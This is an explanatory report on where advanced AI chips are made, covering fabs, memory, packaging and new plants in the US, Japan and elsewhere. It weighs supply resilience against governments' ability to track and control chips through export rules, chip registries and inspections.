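# Spreading advanced chip manufacturing: supply security against control of AI chips

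## How AI chips are made and what governments try to control

Advanced chip manufacturing is the production of the densest and fastest computer chips, in factories (fabs) that build up circuits on silicon discs (wafers). The most sought-after of these chips at present are AI chips, which are processors for training and running large AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known examples. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all AI chips, mostly at its fabs in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies design.

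An earthquake, a blockade or a war could shut those fabs, so governments in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Europe and India are paying companies to build new ones elsewhere. But concentrated production is also useful to governments, because a state with influence over one foundry can learn who receives AI chips and keep them from buyers it distrusts. The United States has restricted sales to China since 2022. Each additional host country offers some protection against a halt in Taiwan but adds another government that has to go along with the restrictions.

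### From design to data centre

Companies without factories, such as Nvidia and AMD, design most AI chips. *How microchips are made*, a guide from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, calls firms that design chips and leave production to others "fabless". Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. Three firms hold 74% of the market for the specialised software that designers use, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain. A chokepoint is a step that so few suppliers can perform that withholding it stops production. When the design is finished, the foundry that will make the chip receives a full set of patterns for its layers. Each pattern goes onto a mask, the blueprint for printing.

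Lithography machines print the chip's patterns on the wafer. According to ASML's *Lithography principles*, light passes through the mask, and optics shrink the pattern and focus it on a photosensitive wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer and fire ions into the silicon to create transistors, the electronic switches that do the computing. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which must line up to within nanometres. Fabs print the layers with the finest features using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), a technology that ASML's *EUV lithography systems* describes as unique to the company. They print the rest with older deep ultraviolet machines. According to ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, the whole process takes thousands of steps and can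 last more than three months. The fab then passes on a wafer full of logic dies, the small rectangles of silicon that carry out the calculations.

Each generation of this manufacturing process is called a node and has a name such as 5 nm or 3 nm. The number once described a dimension on the chip and is now closer to a product name, though a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area. The leading edge is the most advanced manufacturing in volume production. It changes every few years, and in 2026 it covers 3 nm and, increasingly, 2 nm. TSMC attributed 3% of its wafer revenue to 2 nm, 30% to 3 nm and 33% to 5 nm in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). AI chips tend to trail the newest node a little. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, cites the research firm TrendForce as reporting a move of AI chips from 4 nm to 3 nm between late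 2025 and 2026.

Figures for "advanced" chips also need some care because sources define the term differently. TSMC counts chips at 7 nm and below, which brought in 77% of its wafer revenue in that quarter. *AI chip supply chain constraints*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, covers only 3 to 5 nm. Without 7 nm, advanced chips would make up 66% of TSMC's wafer revenue.

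A logic die also needs fast memory beside it, because large AI models move a lot of data in and out of the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) meets this need with stacks of memory chips. It is made by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, and Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists all three as its memory suppliers. HBM has become the largest component cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that it made up about two-thirds of what four large US designers spent on chip components at the end of 2025.

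Advanced packaging combines logic and memory into the unit that people usually mean by an AI chip. TSMC's main method for AI chips is chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which places the logic die and HBM stacks side by side on a thin silicon layer with very dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot provide enough connections between them. Epoch AI estimates that the fab makes the logic die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipment.

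AI chips use very different shares of these inputs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its 3 to 5 nm logic production. The percentages are approximate because Epoch AI infers chip volumes partly from company revenues, but the gap is too wide to be an artefact of the method. The gap explains the order in which shortages appeared. Packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory did. Designers who wanted more logic wafers could outbid the makers of phones and PCs, at least until AI chips moved to 3 nm in large numbers.

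After packaging, contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron assemble the chips into modules and test them. Server makers such as Supermicro, Hewlett Packard and Dell then build the modules into servers and racks with thousands of cheaper parts, including networking, electrical and cooling equipment, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). The racks then go to the data-centre operator. By this stage the chip has a buyer and a delivery address, and in some cases an export licence, which is a government's permission to send controlled goods abroad.

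These steps can take place on different continents. TSMC's plant in Arizona produces wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in volume, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America* reported in 2026 that all of those dies were still shipped across the Pacific for packaging, and that no plant in the United States made HBM. A country can therefore have a leading-edge fab and still be unable to produce finished AI chips by itself.

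### Why a new fab takes years and tens of billions of dollars

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. He was answering a question about Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, in remarks published by SemiWiki, an industry website. At that pace, a project that starts in late 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031, and only if the company already has a working process to install. Developing a new node takes longer. In July 2026 Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, TSMC's next major node after 2 nm, build the capacity and reach high-volume production.

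Building a chip plant, or fab, takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to estimates from the engineering company Exyte, which builds them, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Construction in the United States takes longer because permits are slow and building work doesn't continue around the clock. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* attributes the higher cost of fabs in the United States and Europe to wages as well as slow construction. Its comparison is based on a fab using the older 28 nm process, so the cost gap at 3 nm could be larger or smaller.

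Focus Taiwan, an English-language news service, put the cost of TSMC's first three Arizona fabs at $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the addition would probably cover four or more further plants, including packaging. Much of the expense is for equipment and the conditions it needs. The air in a fab has to be about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside, since one speck of dust can ruin a chip. According to CSET's *The US wants to get better at manufacturing chips*, an article from around 2021 on the website of a Georgetown University research centre, a single EUV machine had over 100,000 parts, cost more than $150 million and took about two years to get.

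A company also has to keep spending, because each node is the most advanced for only a few years. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60 to 64 billion, with 70% to 80% of it for advanced processes. Few firms have the sales to support that, which largely explains why so few remain at the leading edge. TSMC expects its plants abroad to take 2 to 3 percentage points off its gross margin at first and 3 to 4 later. That margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so the extra cost of building abroad looks affordable for TSMC. A rival would find it much harder because it also has to develop the process and find customers, so a government that wants a second supplier has to pay for more than the plant's construction.

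### Resilience and governability

Resilience is the ability of chip supply to continue when one site, company or country stops producing. Supply can be resilient to one kind of loss and not another. A second fab in Taiwan protects customers against a fire in the first but not against a blockade of the island. A TSMC fab in Arizona would help in a blockade, but if TSMC failed to get a new node working, customers would need Samsung or Intel. Resilience also depends on the weakest step, because a shortage of logic dies, memory stacks or packaging capacity limits the output of finished chips.

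Governments want resilience because a halt in production would do damage far beyond AI. The four big AI designers used about 12% of 3 to 5 nm production in 2025, and the rest went into products such as phones, PCs and networking equipment. AI developers would still be badly exposed, because they depend on packaging that comes almost entirely from TSMC.

Governability is how easily governments can track and restrict where AI chips go. Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties make compute governable. It is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in one place, with a power supply that is hard to hide. It is excludable because chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to deliver,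 whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. It is quantifiable because chips can be counted. Its supply chain is also concentrated, since a handful of companies control the critical steps in making chips. Moving fabs to more countries would mainly affect the last of these properties.

One reason to want governability is AI safety. If dangerous capabilities come from very large training runs, a regulator that knows who holds large numbers of chips knows where to look for those runs, and can enforce rules by cutting off supply. Rules that track or limit who gets AI chips and what they are used for are called compute controls. Sastry and colleagues caution that these controls have limits, because better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, some specialised models are dangerous at small scale, and restrictions encourage the excluded country to build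 its own supply chain. They also warn that control over compute could concentrate power in the wrong hands.

Military rivalry has driven most of the restrictions imposed so far. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, the US began requiring licences to export the company's A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia in August 2022 and widened its performance limits in October 2023. In April 2025 it also required a licence for the H20 chip, which led to a $4.5 billion charge for Nvidia. Washington later granted some licences, but at the end of its 2026 fiscal year Nvidia still described itself as effectively shut out of China's data-centre market. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) observes that control over such bottlenecks may give states power that does not come directly from military superiority.

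Verifying compliance with a treaty to limit AI development is a more distant aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes to start by monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication and the steps after them, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. The commentary treats this as feasible because the supply chain is narrow and would be hard to duplicate in secret. It also notes that China already has a domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips, so inspectors at TSMC and its partners would see most but not all of the world's output.

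### Place, owner and law

Who controls a fab's chips depends on three separate facts: where the fab is, which company owns it, and which governments' laws apply to its products. Public debate often treats location alone as decisive.

A fab's location determines which earthquakes or military attacks could shut it down and which authorities can inspect it. Its owner holds the process know-how and decides which customers get capacity. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. A government that attracts a TSMC fab gains a factory inside its borders, but not a domestically owned chipmaker.

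US export controls can apply to chips made and used outside the United States. The licence rules for AI chips depend on both the destination and the buyer's parent company, so a Chinese firm that orders restricted chips for a data centre outside China can still fall under them. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Moving a fab from Taiwan to Arizona may therefore add little to Washington's legal power over its chips, since Washington already had much of that power.

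A single licence can combine these elements. In February 2026 the United States allowed Nvidia to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips were first inspected on US territory, where a 25% import tariff applied. The US government used its legal authority over the sale to bring the chips within its borders. Nvidia did not yet know whether the Chinese government would let them in.

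Moving fabs to more countries can improve supply security but weaken control, and the size of both effects depends on the project. A TSMC fab in Arizona that sends its dies to Taiwan for packaging adds little resilience against a blockade and weakens control only slightly. A complete supply chain under a new owner, in a country whose government might one day refuse to cooperate, could add a great deal of resilience but also greatly weaken control. The commentary on the draft treaty highlights a version of that case, in which a country joins the agreement, builds up its own AI chip industry and then withdraws. The factories would go on producing for many years. Controls can also reduce resilience. Nvidia warns its investors that export rules could limit the alternative locations where it can have its chips made.

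## Where advanced chips are made and where new plants are planned

Taiwan leads in logic fabrication and advanced packaging, South Korea leads in HBM, and one Dutch company supplies every EUV machine. Companies are now building plants that will spread logic fabrication to more countries by about 2030. Packaging and memory production are spreading more slowly.

### Who holds each step

TSMC took 71% of all foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2025, across all processes, old and new, according to the research firm TrendForce. Samsung was second with about 7%. TSMC's share of AI chips is much higher, as it makes almost all of them. Its sales are still shifting towards the processes that AI chips use. In the third quarter of 2026, 2 nm brought in 8% of its wafer revenue, 3 nm 33% and 5 nm 28%, according to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai (*半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*, 2026).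 Together that is 69%, up from 66% a quarter earlier.

Three companies make essentially all HBM. The market-research firm Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix at 57% of HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung at 22% and Micron at 21%. The two South Korean firms together held nearly four-fifths of the market, and they make most of their HBM at home. Micron is American but makes its HBM in Asia, chiefly in Taiwan and Japan. Shares change with each memory generation, and Samsung lost share when it fell behind on the previous one. TSMC is also involved because newer HBM stacks sit on a logic chip called a base die, and *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists HBM base dies among the products that use TSMC's 3 nm capacity.

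Packaging is more concentrated than memory. *Artificial Intelligence* estimates that a single firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that current AI chips need. That firm is TSMC, whose packaging plants are in Taiwan. ASE, which does some of the rest, is also Taiwanese.

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which it assembles at Veldhoven in the Netherlands. It is also the only maker of the next version, High-NA, which prints finer patterns. C.C. Wei of TSMC said in October 2026 that TSMC would start using High-NA in 2030. New fabs in other countries will add customers for ASML without adding a second supplier.

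### The 92% figure

Politicians and journalists often say that Taiwan makes 92% of the world's most advanced chips. The number comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), a study by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of US chipmakers. The study estimates that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's factory capacity for logic chips on processes below 10 nm, and South Korea had the other 8%.

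This claim is narrower than the one usually made, because it covers capacity rather than actual output and leaves out memory. It also depends on the cut-off. Intel's best process in 2019 was called 10 nm, so its fabs fell just outside the category and the United States was counted as having no capacity. Intel later renamed an improved version of that process Intel 7, arguing that it matched what rivals called 7 nm, so the same factories could fall inside or outside the category depending on the label.

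BCG and the association replaced their 92% estimate for Taiwan in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), which uses data for 2022. It put Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nm at 69% and South Korea's at 31%. Samsung expanded in those years, but a change of 23 percentage points in three years seems too large to come from new fabs alone, and some of it may reflect better data on Samsung.

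In late 2023, TrendForce used a broader definition of advanced manufacturing that included 16 nm and 14 nm chips. It estimated that Taiwan had 68% of this foundry capacity and the United States 12%, and expected those shares to be 60% and 17% by 2027. These percentages look close to BCG's for 2022, but they cover a much larger group of factories, many of which could not make a competitive AI chip.

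BCG's 2024 study also has the industry's best-known projection of where capacity below 10 nm will be in 2032: 47% in Taiwan, 28% in the United States, 9% in South Korea, 6% in Europe, 5% in Japan and 2% in China. BCG based it on the projects announced by then, and those have changed a good deal. In the spring of 2024, TSMC's Arizona plan stood at $65 billion, about a quarter of the present total, and Intel still intended to build in Germany. TSMC has also enlarged its plans for Taiwan, so it is hard to tell whether Taiwan's 47% is now too high or too low.

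### The plants outside Taiwan

The table lists the main logic projects outside Taiwan and China. It names each plant's owner because only a rival's plant would help customers if TSMC's process failed.

| Plant | Owner | Process | Volume production | Suited to AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona fab 1 | TSMC | 4 nm | Since late 2024 | Yes |
| Arizona fab 2 | TSMC | 3 nm | Planned for third quarter of 2027 | Yes |
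| Arizona fab 3 | TSMC | 2 nm | Planned before 2030 | Yes |
| Fab 52, Arizona | Intel | 18A (about 2 nm) | Since 2025 | Yes |
| Taylor, Texas | Samsung | 2 nm | Planned for 2026 | Yes |
| Kumamoto fab 1, Japan | TSMC, with Japanese partners | 28 to 12 nm | Since late 2024 | No |
| Kumamoto fab 2, Japan | TSMC, with Japanese partners | 3 nm | Planned for 2028 | Yes |
| Chitose, Japan | Rapidus | 2 nm | Planned for 2027 | Yes, if the process works |
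| Dresden, Germany | TSMC, with European partners | 28 to 12 nm | Planned for 2027 | No |
| Dholera, India | Tata | 110 to 28 nm | Planned from late 2026 | No |

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020, with a planned investment of $12 billion. It raised the planned total to $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026.

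TSMC's pledged US investment almost certainly totals $265 billion, not the $365 billion that President Trump cited at a groundbreaking ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December 2026. Wei said at the ceremony that he was there to announce another $100 billion, and several news outlets repeated Trump's total. Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, described the money as an addition to the $265 billion. However, AFP's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment* (2026) quotes Wei counting $65 billion, then $100 billion to make $165 billion, and then "another 100 billion", which brings the sum to $265 billion. TSMC afterwards confirmed that figure to both AFP and the Associated Press. The $100 billion therefore seems to be the July pledge, announced a second time. AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* calls even the $265 billion aspirational,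 because TSMC has no timeline for reaching it. Wei told analysts in July that the schedule would depend on the market.

The pledge covers 12 plants, and official accounts differ on what they are. TSMC lists six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre as under way, and plans several more fabs and packaging plants. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) adds four facilities to reach 12 and attributes the expansion to a trade deal with Taiwan, whereas Wei attributes it to demand from American customers. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) counts ten logic fabs and two packaging plants, which would make all four additions logic fabs. TSMC confirmed in July that the four or more new plants included packaging, so ten logic fabs is probably an overcount.

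Only fab 1 is in production. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* reports yields, the share of chips that work, comparable to those in Taiwan. That is TSMC's own account, but its customers' volumes suggest the plant works well. Apple expected to get more than 100 million chips from it by the end of 2026, and AMD said it had shipped millions of processors made there. Nvidia's Blackwell wafers come from the same site.

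Fab 2 shows how far the dates can move. TSMC (2022) scheduled 3 nm production there for 2026. In January 2026, Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reported that it was on track to start "by 2028". In October, TSMC brought the start forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN's Taiwanese news summary of its results call, *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). By then TSMC will have been making 3 nm chips in Taiwan for nearly five years. The delay matters less for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI chip designers are only now moving to 3 nm in large numbers and should still want 3 nm chips when the fab opens.

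Production dates for the later fabs are less certain. TSMC broke ground on fab 3 in the spring of 2025, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025), and began early construction of fab 4 in April 2026. Electronics360 gives 2030 as the target for fabs 3 to 6, but Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) describes a construction schedule that already ran past 2030 under the smaller $165 billion plan. Construction of fab 2 had started by December 2022, so that fab will have taken close to five years to reach volume production. As a rough estimate, at that pace fab 3 would start production around the beginning of 2030 and fab 4 about a year later. TSMC may well build faster now that it has suppliers and trained crews on the site, but the plants pledged in July are unlikely to add much supply before the early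 2030s.

TSMC publishes little about the capacity of individual fabs. In 2022 it expected fabs 1 and 2 together to make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month. Wei's longer-term aim is what TSMC calls a gigafab cluster, which SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* defines as a site that makes at least 100,000 wafers a month. TSMC now says the Phoenix site will run A14, which an earlier report relayed by TrendForce had expected to stay centred in Taiwan. TSMC has not said how many Arizona fabs will use A14 or when.

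TSMC may build in Texas as well as Arizona. In October Wei said he had sent a team to assess the state. Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion* reports a possible $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, which TSMC has reportedly made conditional on a property-tax cut. TSMC is also discussing a role in Terafab, which Elon Musk plans to build in Texas. Musk has said that his companies would build and operate it and that TSMC might sublease part. Wei said on the October call, according to the transcript in the Chinese report *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), that various arrangements are possible but that TSMC must operate any fab it takes part in. Musk's companies would choose the fab's customers under his plan, while TSMC would choose them under Wei's condition.

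### Intel and Samsung in the United States

Intel put its 18A process into mass production in Arizona in 2025. It is the only American company with a process close to TSMC's newest, and the US government has owned about a tenth of the company since August 2025. Intel designed 18A first for its own PC and server processors, and it needs outside customers to pay for later processes. It has a limited record in AI chips, and it had TSMC manufacture Gaudi 3, the one it launched in 2024. Intel planned to open a second site, in Ohio, in 2025 but has delayed the opening until 2030 or 2031.

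Samsung chose Taylor, Texas, in 2021 for a $17 billion fab that was to start in 2024. It then struggled to find customers, delayed the opening and switched the plan from 4 nm to 2 nm. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to make its AI6 chip in Taylor. Tesla wants the chip for cars, robots and AI training, and does not sell chips to other data-centre operators. Taylor would be the first large source of AI chips in the United States that relied on neither TSMC's process nor Intel's.

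### Japan and South Korea

Japan has one TSMC site and one domestic challenger. TSMC's first Kumamoto fab, a joint venture with Sony, Denso and Toyota, makes image sensors and car chips on processes far behind those that AI chips need. Its planned capacity is about 55,000 wafers a month. The second fab was to run 6 nm and 7 nm processes, which would have given it little relevance to AI, but in 2026 TSMC changed the plan to 3 nm, which could make current AI chips. TSMC expects volume production there in 2028, though the date could still move because Wei had earlier tied the schedule to customer demand. The company is also adding three other 3 nm fabs, one in Arizona and two in Tainan.

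Rapidus is a much riskier project. A group of Japanese companies founded it in 2022 with heavy state support, and it licensed 2 nm technology from IBM. It opened a pilot line in Chitose, Hokkaido, in 2025 and plans mass production in 2027. Japan had no company near this level when Rapidus began, so the firm has to skip several generations that TSMC, Samsung and Intel worked through one at a time. In 2024, a Japanese research consortium chose the chip designer Tenstorrent to help with a 2 nm AI chip for Rapidus to make. Even with a working prototype, Rapidus would be a long way from yields that could win a large customer from TSMC.

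South Korea already has every step of production except making EUV machines. Samsung is the only company in the world that offers 3 nm and 2 nm logic, HBM and advanced packaging. SK Hynix makes HBM at Icheon and Cheongju and is building a very large new site at Yongin. South Korea's weakness is that few AI chip designers choose Samsung for logic. BCG projects that the country's share of capacity below 10 nm will fall from 31% to 9% by 2032. This is probably due more to growth elsewhere than to closures in South Korea. Even with that smaller share, South Korea could supply complete AI chips without Taiwan, though the volume would depend on how well Samsung's process works.

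South Korean and American memory makers are also adding plants outside South Korea. SK Hynix is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana that is due to start production in 2028. Micron has started a memory fab in Idaho and an HBM packaging plant in Singapore. Even with these plants, HBM production will remain mostly South Korean for the rest of the decade.

### Europe, India and China

TSMC's Dresden plant will mainly serve European makers of car and industrial chips, and will not give Europe a source of AI chips. Its planned capacity is 40,000 wafers a month on 28 nm to 12 nm processes. The plant is a joint venture in which TSMC holds 70% and Bosch, Infineon and NXP hold 10% each. Construction had begun by the time of TSMC's third-quarter 2025 earnings call (Webull, *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

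In 2022 Intel announced two fabs at Magdeburg, which would have been the EU's second leading-edge site. The German government later promised about €10 billion towards the €30 billion cost. Intel paused the project in September 2024 as its losses grew and cancelled it in July 2025. Its fab at Leixlip in Ireland, which has used EUV machines since 2023, therefore remains the most advanced in the EU. Leixlip makes parts of server processors and could in principle make AI chips, but no designer is known to have ordered any there. The Magdeburg case shows that a subsidy can do little when the company receiving it is short of money and customers.

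Tata is building India's first large fab at Dholera in Gujarat, using technology from Powerchip, a Taiwanese foundry. It is planned to make up to 50,000 wafers a month on 110 nm to 28 nm processes, which are suitable for chips for power control, display drivers and cars. The original plan was to produce the first chips by the end of 2026. Moving from 28 nm to the 3 nm process used for new AI chips would require EUV machines and several generations of know-how that Powerchip does not have.

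SMIC, China's largest foundry, already makes AI chips for Huawei on a 7 nm-class process. It uses older deep ultraviolet machines because export controls keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of the country. The older machines cost more to use and yield fewer good chips. China is the one major producer of AI chips whose output Washington and Taipei cannot direct.

### What stays in Taiwan

TSMC plans to build about 70% of its new plants in Taiwan. Wei said in October that it would build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants there over the next several years and five or six elsewhere. TSMC also starts production of its newest node in Taiwan and gives that node priority for its land there, because engineers have to work closely with the research teams while production is getting started. Production at 2 nm began in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung at the end of 2025, and TSMC expects to more than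 double its capacity for the 2 nm family in 2027. Two new 3 nm fabs are due in Tainan, one in the first half of 2027 and the other in the first half of 2028. TSMC plans four fabs in Taichung for the next node, and these are expected to become the world's largest centre for AI chip production, according to the report relayed by TrendForce.

Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in January 2026 that Taiwan and the United States would split capacity at 5 nm and below 85 to 15 in 2030 and 80 to 20 in 2036. He was responding to fears in Taiwan that US pressure to move production would hollow out the industry, so he had a reason to stress how much would stay. Under BCG's projection for 2032, the United States would have about 37% of the two countries' combined capacity below 10 nm. BCG counts Intel's and Samsung's American fabs and uses a wider definition of advanced chips, which may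 explain some of the gap, but the two forecasts still differ on how quickly the Arizona plants will add capacity.

TSMC expects about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below to be in Arizona when the announced fabs are complete. This is compatible with Kung's 20%, which also includes 3 nm and 5 nm, where Taiwan has a large installed base. TSMC already gave the 30% figure in April 2025, when it planned six Arizona fabs, and the city of Phoenix repeated it after the July pledge. Either nobody has updated the figure or TSMC's plans for Taiwan have grown just as fast. In both cases the 30% is for a distant end point with no date, so Kung's 15% is a better guide to 2030.

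### The trip back for packaging

Arizona's share of wafers overstates how many chips the United States could supply if Taiwan were cut off. Nvidia's dies from fab 1 still go to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade would strand them. TSMC's first Arizona packaging plant began early construction only in April 2026. Electronics360 cites reports that two such plants would start by 2028, which looks ambitious given how recently construction began. Amkor, an American packaging company that has agreed to work with TSMC, plans to start production at its own Arizona plant in early 2028.

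TSMC can afford to build more packaging capacity. It allots 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, to packaging, testing, masks and other items. But most of its packaging capacity will stay in Taiwan, close to most of the wafers. A plant in Arizona also needs HBM, all of which will have to come from Asia until the Idaho and Indiana plants are running.

Intel's packaging method, EMIB, offers another way around the bottleneck. It connects the dies through small silicon bridges instead of one large silicon layer, and Intel has packaging plants in New Mexico. Wei conceded in October that a competitor's approach was attractive under some cost conditions, but insisted that CoWoS remained customers' first choice. A designer could in theory have TSMC make its dies in Arizona and Intel package them in New Mexico, which would remove Taiwan from those two steps. Redesigning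 a chip for a different package takes time, though, so this would help in a crisis only if the designer had already prepared for it. Until about 2028, most AI dies made in the United States will depend on Taiwan for packaging.

### How many governments will host AI chip production

Taiwan, the United States, South Korea and China are the only jurisdictions that make logic dies for AI chips today. Japan should become the fifth by about 2030, through TSMC's second Kumamoto fab, Rapidus or both. Germany and India will have new fabs, but these cannot make AI chips. Ireland is a borderline case because it has a suitable Intel fab but no known AI orders.

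The number of jurisdictions rises when the other steps are included. Singapore will package HBM for Micron, and Malaysia may join it, since Intel has built an advanced packaging plant in Penang. That makes seven jurisdictions involved in making AI chips, and the Netherlands is an eighth because it controls the EUV machines. Fewer could produce an AI chip on their own. South Korea can already do every step once it has the machines. The United States might be able to do the same in modest volume by 2030 if the packaging and memory plants open on time.

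TSMC would run fabs suited to AI chips in Taiwan, the United States and Japan, three of the five logic jurisdictions. For chip designers, the alternatives to TSMC outside China would be Samsung, Intel and perhaps Rapidus. These companies' planned AI-capable fabs are all in South Korea, the United States, Japan and Ireland.

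## How a small number of factories makes AI chips traceable

Almost every AI chip passes through one of a small number of plants. A government that could count the chips leaving those plants would know how many exist, and could try to trace each one to its owner. Some researchers therefore see the concentration of chipmaking as an advantage worth keeping, even though it leaves supply vulnerable to disruption.

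### Why fewer producers make control easier

Sastry and colleagues made this argument early and in full in 2024. They hold that concentration strengthens the other three properties that make compute governable. Chips are easier to deny to a buyer when one company makes nearly all of them, because a buyer it refuses has few other suppliers. They are easier to count because the count can begin at a few plants. They are easier to detect because a regulator who knows how many chips left the plants can tell when some are missing from declared data centres.

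The argument also depends on new producers appearing slowly. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply chain as inelastic, meaning that output is hard to raise quickly. Their example is EUV lithography, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. They add that these market conditions could change, and governability with them.

The paper describes three uses for this kind of control. Governments could learn who is able to build advanced AI, direct chips towards some projects over others, and enforce rules by withholding chips. The paper's proposal most relevant to factories is an international registry of AI chips. It presents the registry as an illustration, and its many authors disagree about which of its proposals would be desirable. A registry would show only who holds the chips. Most AI developers rent computing power from cloud companies, so a regulator would also need those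 companies' records to learn who was using the chips and for what.

TSMC plays a smaller part in tracing chips than its market share suggests. A foundry knows which designer ordered a chip but often not which data centre will run it. Several other companies handle the chip in between, and there are many more such companies than foundries. TSMC can therefore provide a reliable starting count, but finding where the chips end up requires records from those companies.

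### Following a chip from the fab to the data centre

Scher and Thiergart (2024) knew of no central system that tracked the world's AI chips. Their report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describes how governments could build one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* turns similar ideas into treaty articles, under which monitoring would continue until the finished chips were installed in a declared data centre.

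Inspectors first need a list of the plants that can make AI chips or their main parts. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the most advanced AI chips, compared with tens of thousands of data centres worldwide. Each host government has to make its plants register, then share the list with other governments. It would be hard to leave a new fab off the list. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the detection of new fabs as highly ready, which in their scheme means that there is no technical obstacle.

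Each chip then needs a serial number or another permanent mark. Sastry and colleagues say it is still an open question how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. One idea is to use a chip's own physical irregularities as a fingerprint. They think a fab is unlikely to under-report its output, and suggest that inspectors could check by fitting counters to the manufacturing equipment or by comparing reported output with purchases of materials. The host government would need to require the marking by law. It would also need to see how many working chips each plant makes, which would reveal yields that foundries prefer to keep private.

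**Recording transfers.** Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a shared ledger, which auditors could use to find missing chips and identify who was responsible. The draft treaty requires governments to give at least 14 days' notice before AI chips move, even within one country. The treaty's technical body must approve each move, although it would normally approve sales between members. Shipments abroad require the sending and receiving governments to cooperate, and each needs legal power over the companies that handle the chips. Barnett and colleagues also rate shipment tracking as highly ready.

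Governments would then audit inventories to check that the chips are where the ledger places them. Under the draft treaty, each member has 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and must update it at least every 90 days. The rule covers clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction.

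Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check a random sample of the listed chips, which takes much less work than a full count. If 1% of the chips in a data centre were missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Detecting a smaller share of missing chips requires a larger sample. Audits need the consent of the country where the data centre is located. That country may have no chip industry, so concentrated production does little to reduce the number of countries that must agree.

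Inspectors at the fabs would check that output matches the records. Barnett and colleagues rate fab inspections as only moderately ready, meaning they would take significant work to put into practice. The host country would have to admit foreign officials to plants full of trade secrets, and any arrangement with Taiwan would have to accommodate a government that most states do not recognise.

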